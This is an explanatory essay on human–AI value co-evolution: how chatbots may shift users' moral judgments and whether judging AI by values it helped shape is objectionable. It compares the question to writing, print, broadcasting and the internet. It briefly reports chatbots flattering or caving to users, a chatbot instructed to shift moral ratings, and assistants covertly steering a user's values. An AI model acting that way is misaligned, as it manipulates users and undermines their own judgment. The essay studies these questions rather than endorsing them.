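# Whether human–AI value co-evolution is objectionable in itself

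## What is human–AI value co-evolution, and what would make it objectionable in itself?

Human–AI value co-evolution is a repeated process in which human values shape AI systems and those systems shape human values. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and talking with chatbots sometimes changes what people approve of. People may therefore end up judging AI by a standard that AI helped to make. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, consider this a serious problem. Skeptics think it is normal for any influential technology.

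In one cycle of the process, a woman might ask a chatbot whether she has to take her ageing father into her home. The answer is mostly about her health and setting boundaries, with little on what children owe their parents. She finds it helpful and gives it a thumbs-up. Over the next few months she approaches other family questions the same way, and she recommends this approach to strangers on a forum. The developer trains its next model on ratings like hers and on text that includes her forum posts. The new model emphasizes boundaries slightly more. When the developer then asks people whether the new model gives good advice about families, the woman and her readers are among those who answer.

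The woman is fictional, but there is evidence for several steps of her story. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude were requests for guidance on what to do in one's own life. Ethics was one of nine topics, though health, careers, relationships and money made up three-quarters of the requests. People also seem to act on the advice they get. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice.

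*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,269 subjects read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, then judged whether pushing was right. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT and saw its reasons, 70% of those advised to push judged it right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without the reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, and the reasons made no significant difference. So these subjects adopted a verdict, but there is little sign that they adopted a way of weighing moral considerations. The advice dated from December 2022, and the finding about reasons may not hold generally. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues varied the quality of an AI's justifications and found that people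 seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad ones.

Users' conversations with one model can also shape later models. Anthropic studied conversations in which users pushed back and Claude gave in with flattery or easy agreement. It built artificial relationship scenarios from those patterns and used them to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, to flatter people less. Claude produced two answers for each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well it had kept to Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic adds that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that studies mainly measure AI's influence on people and leave out people's influence on AI.

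### Terms

A value here is a standard that a person or society uses to judge what is good, right or worth wanting, and it lasts longer than an opinion on one issue. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances from deeper principles that guide a person across situations. If the woman wants reassurance tonight, that is a momentary preference. If she thinks her father should move to a particular nursing home, that is an opinion. Her value is the weight she gives to a parent's claims against her own, in this decision and later ones. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) attributes values to culture, society and significant life experiences, and adds that a person's behavior also shapes them in turn.

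The distinction matters because experiments often measure something narrower than values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed half of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to push ratings above the midpoint of a nine-point scale down and ratings below it up. The average for the harshly rated acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues say their control analyses rule out this explanation. A larger problem is that participants rated the same scenarios each time, so a changed rating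 of the manager could reflect a changed standard about nepotism or only a changed view of this manager. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently, which is some reason to doubt that participants' standards changed, though Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality. The study is decent evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgments for two weeks, but weaker evidence that it can change values in the sense used here.

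An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct an AI system to conform to, such as user preferences, public input or a written statement of principles. Values can change while the target stays the same. For example, a company can leave its written principles untouched for ten years, but the people who judge whether a model follows them will have changed in that time.

The phrase "human-AI value co-evolution" appears in a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which also puts the idea into mathematics. V stands for a user's values and M for a personal assistant's model of those values, both as points in a space. At each step M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V, and V moves a fraction α of the way toward M:

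M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t))

The full model adds other pressures on the user, such as friends, random exploration and feedback from society. If α is zero, the assistant only learns from the user. If λ is zero, it only influences the user. Co-evolution needs both to be above zero. Without the other pressures, λV + αM stays constant, so for small λ and α the user and the assistant meet at (λV₀ + αM₀)/(λ + α), where V₀ and M₀ are their starting points. If the user starts at 0 and the assistant at 1, with λ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, they meet at 0.25. Anyone who checks at that point will find that the assistant matches the user perfectly, but this is partly because the user moved from 0 to 0.25.

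That check is an instance of circularity, which occurs when people judge something by a standard that it helped to form. Circularity does not require co-evolution. If a chatbot had already changed its users' standards and its developer then stopped all training, users would still judge the chatbot by the changed standards.

Both can be cases of technomoral change, which is change in moral norms, values or concepts that a technology helps to cause. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, give the mechanical ventilator as an example. Once doctors could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, people had to decide whether doctors should be allowed to do so to preserve organs for donation, and this led to a new understanding of death, brain death. Danaher and Sætra mean changes in what people believe to be good or right and in how they act on those beliefs.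 They take no position on whether what really is good or right also changes.

### How models acquire values

A language model picks up values at several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection and absorbs the writers' judgments along with grammar and facts. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of requests with suitable answers. In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare answers. The developer typically trains a second model to predict which answers they would prefer, then adjusts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Some developers also write down principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, and have models use them to generate or grade training examples. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data capture short-term preferences. Preference training therefore often conveys people's values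 only as far as their momentary preferences reflect them.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied which stage of training after pretraining most affects a model's values. At intervals during training, they asked Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models questions such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define a model's value on a topic as its average stance, which is closer to an opinion as defined above. Fine-tuning on examples had the largest effect. In one small Llama model, training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a machine-generated set of tasks, moved toward support for immigration. Ordinary preference training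 then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same values. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutral answers to GPT-3.5, which produced WildChat's answers and tended to give neutral, refusal-style replies. If they are right, one model's tendencies passed to another through records of its conversations with people.

### Three kinds of objection

Someone could object to human–AI value co-evolution in itself, because of features it happens to have, or because of its results. People can object to a judge's work in the same three ways. Many people think a judge should not hear a lawsuit against herself, even if she would rule correctly, so they object to the arrangement in itself. If a judge holds trials in secret or hurries through forty cases in a morning, the objection is to features of her court, and it disappears once she opens the trials to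 the public or slows down. If her rulings send innocent people to prison, the objection is to the results.

Value co-evolution is objectionable in itself if something is wrong with it even when it is slow, open and easy to resist, and even when people's values improve. Other objections are to its features, for example that the influence is hidden or that a few companies control it. Others are to its results, such as leaving people with worse values or with values that no longer respond to experience and argument.

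The claim that the loop is wrong in itself is the hardest to defend. It can be true even if benefits outweigh the wrong, but it has to be true of every such loop, so a single loop with nothing regrettable about it would refute it. Much of the worry in the research is instead about a loop's features or its results. Teng and colleagues are alarmed by two features, that participants did not seem to notice the persuasion and that companies build chatbots for profit. Qiu and colleagues fear a result, that whole populations will settle on false beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues warn of another, value lock-in, in which values stop responding to new experience, argument or circumstances.

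At least three complaints could still support the claim that the loop is wrong in itself.

The most obvious objection is that people would be judging AI by values it helped shape, which is circular. If a chatbot has changed what people count as good advice, their approval seems to be a weaker check on its advice. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that developers treat data on human preferences as an independent source of truth in training, when the model may already have influenced those preferences.

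Another complaint is that people's values stop being their own. Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person believes the forest matters but, while talking with an assistant, is pressured without noticing to put economic needs first. Sharma and colleagues call the resulting judgment "inauthentic". They hold that a value is something "each person must discover for themselves", and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering that user "however well-intentioned" it is. This comes close to an objection to the loop in itself, since good intentions do not remove it. But they also say that deferring to someone else is not inherently a problem, and that changing people's behavior is different from disempowering them. The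 most severe patterns they looked for appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so approval ratings are a poor way to detect it.

The remaining complaint is that something other than humans is helping to shape human values. When Krügel and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's reasoned advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" in the trolley experiment, 75% or 18% of people judged it right to push, depending on the advice. These figures did not differ significantly from those for people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT. Anyone who makes this complaint therefore has to explain why a non-human source matters morally even when it makes no measurable difference to how far people follow the advice.

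Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. If a panel of people who had never used AI examined the woman's new standard about parents and approved of it, that would largely answer the worry about circular judgment, but she might still have absorbed the standard without noticing. If she instead thought it over for years and made it fully her own, a machine would still have had a part in it.

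Skeptics reply with the precedent argument, which holds that writing, print, broadcasting and the internet also changed the values that people later used to judge them. If this circularity did not make those media objectionable, it cannot by itself make AI objectionable. Those who think AI is different answer that it reaches more people faster, tailors what it tells them to each person, and shapes values that can directly enter the training of its successors. In their view, the older media show at most that people can live with a weaker loop.

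## Did writing, print, broadcasting and the internet change the values used to judge them?

The precedent argument fails if earlier media changed only values that people didn't use to judge those media. Suppose television leads people in a village to want smaller families. Circularity arises only if the villagers then judge television by this new value, for instance by praising programs in which mothers have two children and a job. If they still judge television by whether it keeps children from their homework, it has changed their values but not the standard they use to judge it.

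Danaher and Sætra list six ways in which a technology can change morality. It can give people new options, or make their existing options easier or harder to take. It can create new relationships, change what people expect of each other in existing ones, or shift power between them. It can also change how people perceive a situation, through new information or new metaphors. Many of their examples from communications involve no circularity. Anonymous comments make it easier to break the norm of politeness, and online price comparison gave American car buyers enough power that salespeople became more honest with them.

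Email is a more useful example for the skeptic. Because it lets people answer at any hour, many workplaces expect prompt replies and criticize slow ones. Anyone who has absorbed that expectation will find a letter too slow, and so will rate email highly by a standard that email helped to create.

The contraceptive pill is a better-documented case, though it is not a medium. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) treat it as part of a technomoral revolution, which they define as a radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. In the early 1970s, 29% of Americans judged sex before marriage "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s 55% did. The older morality tied sex to marriage and reproduction, which gave people a reason to condemn the pill. The pill helped to weaken that morality by reliably separating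 sex from pregnancy. Hopster and colleagues attribute the change partly to other causes. Individualism was growing, more women were going out to work, and campaigners such as Margaret Sanger had helped to pay for the research because they already wanted women to have more sexual freedom.

Cultures that traditionally farmed with ploughs have slightly less equal gender norms today than cultures that used hoes and digging sticks, even after researchers account for income, religion and many other factors. But nobody knows what the plough cultures' norms were before the plough arrived, or how much they have changed since. Writing poses the same problem, because most of what historians know about early societies comes from people who could write.

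### Writing

Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, contains the best-known early complaint about writing. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will have the opposite effect, because people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories. He adds that they will read about many things without proper teaching, so they will seem wise when they are not. Socrates then says that a text cannot answer questions and needs its author to defend it.

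Thamus and Socrates judge writing by standards that suit a culture of speech: a well-stocked memory and the ability to explain oneself under questioning. Few people today would criticize a book because its readers cannot recite it. The second standard has lasted better, since teachers still worry about students who have read something without understanding it. If writing caused people to care less about memory, this is the kind of case the skeptic needs. However, the dialogue only records a standard that one philosopher attributed to Socrates, which is not evidence of what caused later readers to apply a different one.

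Even Plato's standard may have owed something to writing. Walter Ong, in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), built on the work of the classicist Eric Havelock to argue that Plato's analytical way of thinking was possible only because writing had begun to change how Greeks thought. If Ong is right, Plato criticized writing using habits of mind that writing had given him, and the debate was circular from the start. This would be very hard to confirm, because there is no comparable Greek critic who did not know writing.

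In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that societies without writing adjust their stories about the past to fit the present, usually without noticing. One of their examples comes from Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, when the British first recorded the story of its founder, he had seven sons, one for each of the state's divisions. Two of the divisions then disappeared. When researchers recorded the story again sixty years later, he had five sons.

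Only someone with the earlier record could catch the discrepancy. Once people have such records, they can start to treat agreement with old documents as a test of whether a history is true. Writing does much better on that test than memory, so a society that adopts the test has a new reason to prefer writing. Goody and Watt's example makes this change easy to imagine, but it describes only conditions without writing and doesn't follow a society as its standard changes.

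*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), by Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, is the most important check on these large claims. In most places people learn to read at school, so it is hard to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai of Liberia were an exception. Some had learned English at school, some had learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, and others had learned the Vai people's own script from friends or relatives and used it for letters and personal records. Scribner and Cole compared these groups with each other and with people who could not read. Those who had been to school were better at several reasoning tasks, above all at explaining their answers. Those who knew only the Vai script showed no general advantage in abstract thinking or logic, but they did better on a few tasks similar to what they used the script for, such as giving clear instructions to someone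 who was not present.

Scribner and Cole tested thinking and memory, so their results are not direct evidence about values. But the results do weaken Ong's account of how writing had its effects. If learning a script does not make people reason more abstractly, it probably does not make them admire abstract reasoning more or value a good memory less. Any such change probably depends on how schools, courts and governments use writing.

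English law is a case where historians can see both the earlier standard and the later one, as Michael Clanchy describes in *From Memory to Written Record* (1979). In a dispute between King Henry I and Archbishop Anselm early in the twelfth century, the king's side argued that the word of three bishops should outweigh a letter from the pope, which they dismissed as inked sheepskin with a lump of lead attached. Over the next two centuries the royal government produced and kept far more documents, and people of all ranks came to need them to prove what they owned. A charter, which would once have seemed a poor substitute for a witness, became the better proof. People came to trust documents largely by using them, and then applied that trust to further documents.

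This is decent evidence of circularity, but the standard that changed was mainly one of proof, about whom or what to believe. The change is relevant to values, since the standard determined who could rightfully claim a piece of land, though it is quite different from a change in what people thought was good or worth wanting.

### Print

Scholars have long given the printing press a large part in the Protestant Reformation. Jared Rubin tested the idea in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Cities with presses may also have been richer or more literate, so he used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to separate the effect of the press from these differences. Printing spread outward from Mainz, and nearer cities tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with how their residents would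 later respond to Luther. Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, once Rubin had allowed for other differences between cities, distance from Mainz affected their religion only through printing. A city's religion is also an imperfect measure of its residents' values, since princes and town councils often chose it. But a change of religion on this scale altered what very many people thought they owed to God, the Church and each other, so Rubin's study is fairly strong evidence that print changed some values.

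Approval of print may have been circular, because if print helped to make many people Protestant, it also helped to create an audience disposed to approve of it. Protestants taught that believers should read the Bible for themselves, and by that standard a machine for making cheap Bibles is excellent. John Foxe, the English chronicler of Protestant martyrs, wrote in praise of printing that it would finish the pope unless he abolished it. The Catholic Church, which judged books by whether they spread heresy, issued a Roman index of forbidden books in 1559. That print created a more favorable audience for itself is an inference from what Protestants believed, as Rubin did not measure anyone's opinion of printing. Print also did not create the belief that people should read the Bible for themselves. English religious dissenters were copying out translations of it by hand in the late fourteenth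 century, before Gutenberg was born.

Lynn Hunt argued in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that novels told through letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*, led readers to empathize with servants, women and others unlike themselves. She thought this made it easier to believe that all people had the same rights. Her evidence is that these novels were most popular in the decades before the American and French declarations of rights, and that readers sent tearful letters to the novelists. Both are also consistent with sentimental novels and talk of rights having a common cause. Samuel Moyn argues in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that human rights in the present sense became widely influential only in the 1970s. If he is right, novels of the 1740s and 1760s can explain at most a distant forerunner of the idea.

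Popular newspapers may also have helped to end dueling in Britain. Hopster and colleagues report the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that cartoons mocking duelists were one reason dueling ceased to be respectable. They give more weight to pistols, which middle-class men could use without years of fencing lessons, so that dueling no longer marked a man as an aristocrat. Either way, the value that changed was gentlemanly honor. Nobody judged newspapers by how well they upheld the duel, so the change was not circular.

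The best evidence of circularity for print is the rise of press freedom, which nobody could have valued before there were presses. In England, printers long needed official permission, and John Milton attacked this system in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without permission. When Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, the House of Commons gave mostly practical reasons, such as the printing guild's monopoly and the delays to imported books, and did not appeal to any right to print freely. Official recognition of the principle came later. Sweden passed a law protecting press freedom in 1766, Virginia called it a bulwark of liberty in 1776, and France's declaration of 1789 listed free speech, writing and printing among the most precious rights.

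In 1600 an official would have judged a press by whether it had permission and whether its books were loyal and orthodox. By 1800 many educated people in Britain, France and America would have judged it by whether it was free. Print contributed to this new standard by giving people something new to judge and by carrying the pamphlets and newspapers in which they argued about how to judge it. People in England had lived with unlicensed printing for decades before most of them thought of it as a right, which suggests that experience of the medium helped to form the value.

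Print alone cannot have changed the standard for judging the press, because presses operated in Russia for centuries under heavy censorship. Religious toleration and rivalry between political parties also mattered in England, and we cannot observe how the eighteenth century would have gone without them. The standard almost certainly changed, and the press was probably one of the main causes.

### Broadcasting

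Researchers can study the effects of broadcasting more rigorously, because signals reached some places years before others. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea did this for Brazil in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). The network Rede Globo dominated Brazilian soap opera production, and the families in its soap operas were very small. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. As Globo's signal spread, women in areas that received it became about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a fall of around 5%. The effect was larger among poorer women. A rival network that relied on imported programs had no such effect, which suggests that the soap operas mattered more than television in general. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to give their children the names of current characters.

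However, having fewer children is a change in behavior, and people can change their behavior without changing their values. Some of these women may already have wanted fewer children and learned from the soap operas that a small family was respectable.

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster asked about attitudes directly in *The Power of TV* (2009). They followed households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable television during that time. After it arrived, women named fewer situations in which they thought it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more say in household decisions. The differences in attitudes and behavior between these villages and Indian cities shrank by 45% to 70%. Cable companies did not choose villages at random, but attitudes in the villages that got cable had not been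 moving in this direction before it arrived.

Beliefs about when a husband may beat his wife are closer to values than the judgments about single scenarios that Teng and colleagues changed with a chatbot. Television could still have changed only the women's answers and not their beliefs, by teaching them what educated city people, such as those who conduct surveys, like to hear. Jensen and Oster found that fertility fell too, which makes this less likely.

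Elizabeth Levy Paluck's experiment in Rwanda distinguished people's personal beliefs from their views of what was socially accepted, which surveys often conflate. Radio had helped to incite the 1994 genocide, and a decade later a radio soap opera about two communities in conflict was meant to promote reconciliation. Paluck randomly assigned some Rwandan communities to listen to it and others to listen to a soap opera about health, in groups over a year. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009) reports that the reconciliation program changed what listeners thought was socially accepted, on matters such as marriage between groups and open disagreement, but did little to change their personal beliefs.

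Listeners also behaved differently. When the study ended, each group received a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had heard the health program tended to hand them to a local official without much discussion. Groups that had heard the reconciliation program argued more about what to do and more often decided to look after them together.

Paluck's result makes the other two studies harder to interpret. A Brazilian woman who has fewer children, or an Indian woman who tells an interviewer that wife-beating is wrong, may have changed her values or her impression of what her neighbors accept. La Ferrara, Jensen and their colleagues did not separate these possibilities. The distinction may fade with time, since children who grow up under a changed norm often adopt it as their own, but a year-long experiment is too short to show whether this happens.

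None of the three studies is direct evidence of circularity, because none of the researchers examined how people judged radio or television. A skeptic might still argue for circularity by pointing out that people judge a medium partly by its effects. A woman who has come to believe from watching television that small families are better may count the falling birth rate as one of television's benefits, whereas her grandmother would have counted it as a harm. On this reasoning, any medium that changes widely held values will also change at least some of the standards by which people judge it.

 

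The inference still needs evidence that people do judge television in this way. They may enjoy the programs without connecting them to the birth rate, or they may still judge television by older standards, such as whether it is truthful, decent or a waste of time. Regulators certainly used older standards. In the Radio Act of 1927, the US Congress told officials to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that radio had not shaped, since Congress borrowed it from the law on railways and other utilities.

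### The internet

Much of the experimental evidence about the internet concerns how social media platforms order posts. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* recounts that the same collaboration also tried showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources and fewer reshared posts, and that neither step changed attitudes.

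A later experiment provides evidence that feeds can influence political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 25% of the people assigned to the algorithm afterwards considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching to the algorithm also moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

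Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative activists and fewer by news organizations, and some users began to follow the activists, whose posts would then appear in either feed. At the end of the study, people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that the researchers could not measure, which could explain part of the asymmetry. Still, the Meta experiment removed an influence that people had lived with for years, which is a poor way to find out what that influence had already done. Testing the effects of print or television by asking people to give them up for a month would have the same problem.

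The experiment on X changed opinions more clearly than values. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from Hodler's university, St.Gallen, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Some other effects of feeds fade quickly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down in people's feeds on X. People who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger while using the feed, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more, but neither difference was significant after the experiment.

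People's choices of whom to follow suggest some circularity. A user's list of followed accounts seems to record what she likes, and it strongly affects what she sees later. If X's engineers took that list as proof that their algorithm suited her, they would be relying on choices that the algorithm had prompted. But these are preferences about content, and Gauthier and colleagues did not ask whether anyone's idea of a good feed had changed.

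Google Glass provides much more direct evidence. Glass was a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display, and its early users could film or search the web while talking to someone. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions about Glass to see how people used the word "privacy". They were interested in a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can easily steer a technology while its effects are unknown, but find it hard to change once they know them. In their version, the technology can also change the values people will use to judge it, so nobody knows early on what those values will be.

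Privacy was one of the main standards by which people judged Google Glass, and discussions about Glass gave privacy new meanings. According to Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, the practices around Glass did not fit the dominant definition of privacy as control over information. Several other conceptions appeared alongside that definition without replacing it, with consequences for how people make memories, communicate and behave in public. Nickel and colleagues warn that groups with different conceptions may struggle to find shared rules for settling disputes.

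This is a small-scale example of the second claim the skeptic needs, observed as it happened. People who comment online about a new gadget are not a cross-section of society, and a new use of a word in an argument may not last long enough to count as a change of values. The example also suggests that a technology can help to form a standard and then fail to meet it, since Google stopped selling the first version of Glass to the public in 2015, after many complaints about privacy.

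In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to be left alone, largely because of instant photography and intrusive newspapers. Danaher and Sætra observe that new technologies have always challenged and reshaped privacy, and they expect the internet, camera phones and machine learning to keep challenging it.

### How strong the premise is

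| Medium | Evidence that it changed some values | Evidence that it changed the values used to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Weak for literacy in general, better for its use in law and government | Moderate, but mostly about standards of proof |
| Print | Fairly strong for religion, weaker for human rights | Strong that the standard changed, moderate that print was a main cause |
| Broadcasting | Strong for behavior and perceived norms, less clear for personal beliefs | Very little |
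| Internet | Good for political opinions, little for lasting values | Direct for privacy, but from a narrow case |

The skeptic's premise is best supported for print and least supported for broadcasting, even though broadcasting has some of the best evidence of cause and effect. Economists and psychologists could measure births and attitudes before and after a signal arrived, but they had no particular reason to ask villagers what standards they used to judge television. The evidence that a medium changed the standards used to judge it comes mainly from historians and philosophers, who can trace how a standard changed but cannot test whether it would have changed without the medium.

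A precedent does not have to hold for every medium, so press freedom may be enough. But it differs from the case of the woman who asks a chatbot about her father. Presses, cameras and Google Glass raised questions that existing values did not settle, and people worked out new standards largely by arguing in public, often against the medium's owners or users. The woman absorbs a standard from the advice itself and then approves of the advice. Foxe's readers are a closer match, because print may have helped make them Protestant and they then approved of printing, but the circularity in their case is an inference.

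## Why do skeptics say that circularity alone is no defect?

The skeptics' precedent argument has three premises:

1. At least one earlier medium, such as print, helped to form values that people later used to judge it. This premise is historical.
2. That circularity did not by itself make the medium objectionable. This premise is moral.
3. If circularity by itself does not make one medium objectionable, it does not by itself make another one objectionable. This is the appeal to like treatment.

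Skeptics conclude that circularity does not by itself make AI objectionable. This conclusion follows if their premises are true and AI counts as a medium, but it does not answer objections to AI's features or results.

The rise of press freedom gives reasonable support to the historical premise, but history cannot establish the moral premise. We may learn from records that people went on printing books, but not whether they were right to. Skeptics need philosophical arguments for that, and those arguments apply well beyond the media. People have always judged their parents, schools and churches partly by standards they learned from them. If that circularity is no defect, skeptics hardly need the history of print to make their case.

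### Judging values from the inside

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship at sea. The sailors can never put into dry dock and rebuild it from the best materials, so they have to replace one plank at a time while standing on the others. Neurath was writing about science, where he thought any statement could be revised, even an observer's report of what she had just seen.

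Skeptics can extend Neurath's image to values. Someone who wonders whether AI has distorted her view of privacy has to rely on her views about honesty, fairness and harm, even though those have been influenced too, because none of her standards are free of influence. The sailors, however, need enough sound planks to stand on while they make repairs. So the image makes it plausible that people can examine some of their values using the rest, but it doesn't show that they could cope if most of their values changed at once. People may also fail to notice that their values have become worse, whereas sailors notice a leak.

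The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a kind of circular justification in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that people justify rules of inference by checking them against the inferences they accept, and justify inferences by checking them against the rules. They amend a rule that leads to an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but thought that "this circle is a virtuous one".

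John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. Suppose the woman with the ageing father believes that children should repay their parents for raising them, but also that a friend whose father beat her owes him nothing. These beliefs conflict, so she might limit her principle to parents who treated their children decently. She probably got both beliefs from her upbringing, and she used only her own values to decide which to change, yet her new view seems better than the old one.

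Goodman and Rawls defended reflective equilibrium, a circle of reasons in which judgments and principles support each other. The circle in value co-evolution is causal. A chatbot can change what a user counts as good advice without giving her a reason to trust the new standard. Reflective equilibrium therefore supports the skeptic only indirectly, by showing how people could justify a standard without tracing it to a source free of influence.

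Rawls also excluded judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A critic could also exclude judgments that a company's product has altered without the user noticing. The skeptic can agree, but say that the problem with these judgments is the company's interest and the user's ignorance. A judgment that the product had altered openly, with good reasons, would be just as circular but should not be excluded.

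### Values as tools

The American pragmatist John Dewey saw general values as something like hypotheses. People carry them over from earlier experience, try them out in new situations and revise them when they work badly. On this view, we should expect technology to change values, since it keeps producing new situations.

*Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel 2022) briefly states an account that van de Poel and Olya Kudina built on Dewey's. It begins with a situation that people find unsettling before they can say what is wrong. They apply their existing values to it, and if these do not fit, they start to inquire. Sometimes they reinterpret a value only for the case in hand, as they did with privacy and Google Glass. Sometimes the new interpretation spreads to other cases. Sometimes a value emerges that had no real predecessor, such as sustainability.

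The right to be forgotten is an example of a new interpretation that spread. The early internet encouraged the idea that it was good to store everything forever. Then people began to suffer for it. One teacher, for example, lost a job over an old Facebook photo with bottles of alcohol in it. By 2014 a European court had ruled that people could ask Google to remove some links about them. The idea was not wholly new, since a British law of 1974 already let people leave some old convictions behind, but experience of the internet gave it a much wider use.

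This example helps the skeptic because it shows that a technology can help to form the standard for judging it and still be judged unfavorably. The internet helped to form a standard, and people then judged that the internet fell short of it. Van de Poel and Kudina give a similar example from AI. Machine-learning systems whose workings nobody could follow led people to value explainability, and people now criticize such systems for lacking it.

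On the pragmatist account, though, values change because someone notices a problem and investigates. The woman who asks about her father may never feel that anything is wrong. If her standard shifts a little with each pleasant conversation, she has not tested it as a hypothesis and found it inadequate. Dewey's ideas support revising values through inquiry, but not approving of whatever values people end up with. The skeptic can concede this and still say that people should be bothered by the missing inquiry rather than the circularity.

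### Where a value came from

Explaining what caused a belief does not show that the belief is false. Suppose a reader in 1852 came to oppose slavery because *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made her cry. A historian could explain her change of mind by the novel, cheap printing and a fashion for sentimental fiction. That explanation would not count against her belief that slavery was wrong. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of its origin.

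In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) draws a related distinction between explaining a change of values and judging whether it was good. One of his examples is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands, where family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives because these often failed and the doctors did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was reliable, so many doctors came to see prescribing it as acceptable or even desirable. That helps to explain how the pill spread and sexual morality loosened. But a person could fully accept this explanation and welcome the change, deplore it or think it morally unimportant.

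The same goes for an AI that leads people to believe that children owe their parents less. Those people may have become wiser or more selfish, and the AI's involvement does not settle which. It may make their approval of the AI weaker evidence that the change was good, but weak evidence does not make the change wrong.

### Large models as cultural technologies

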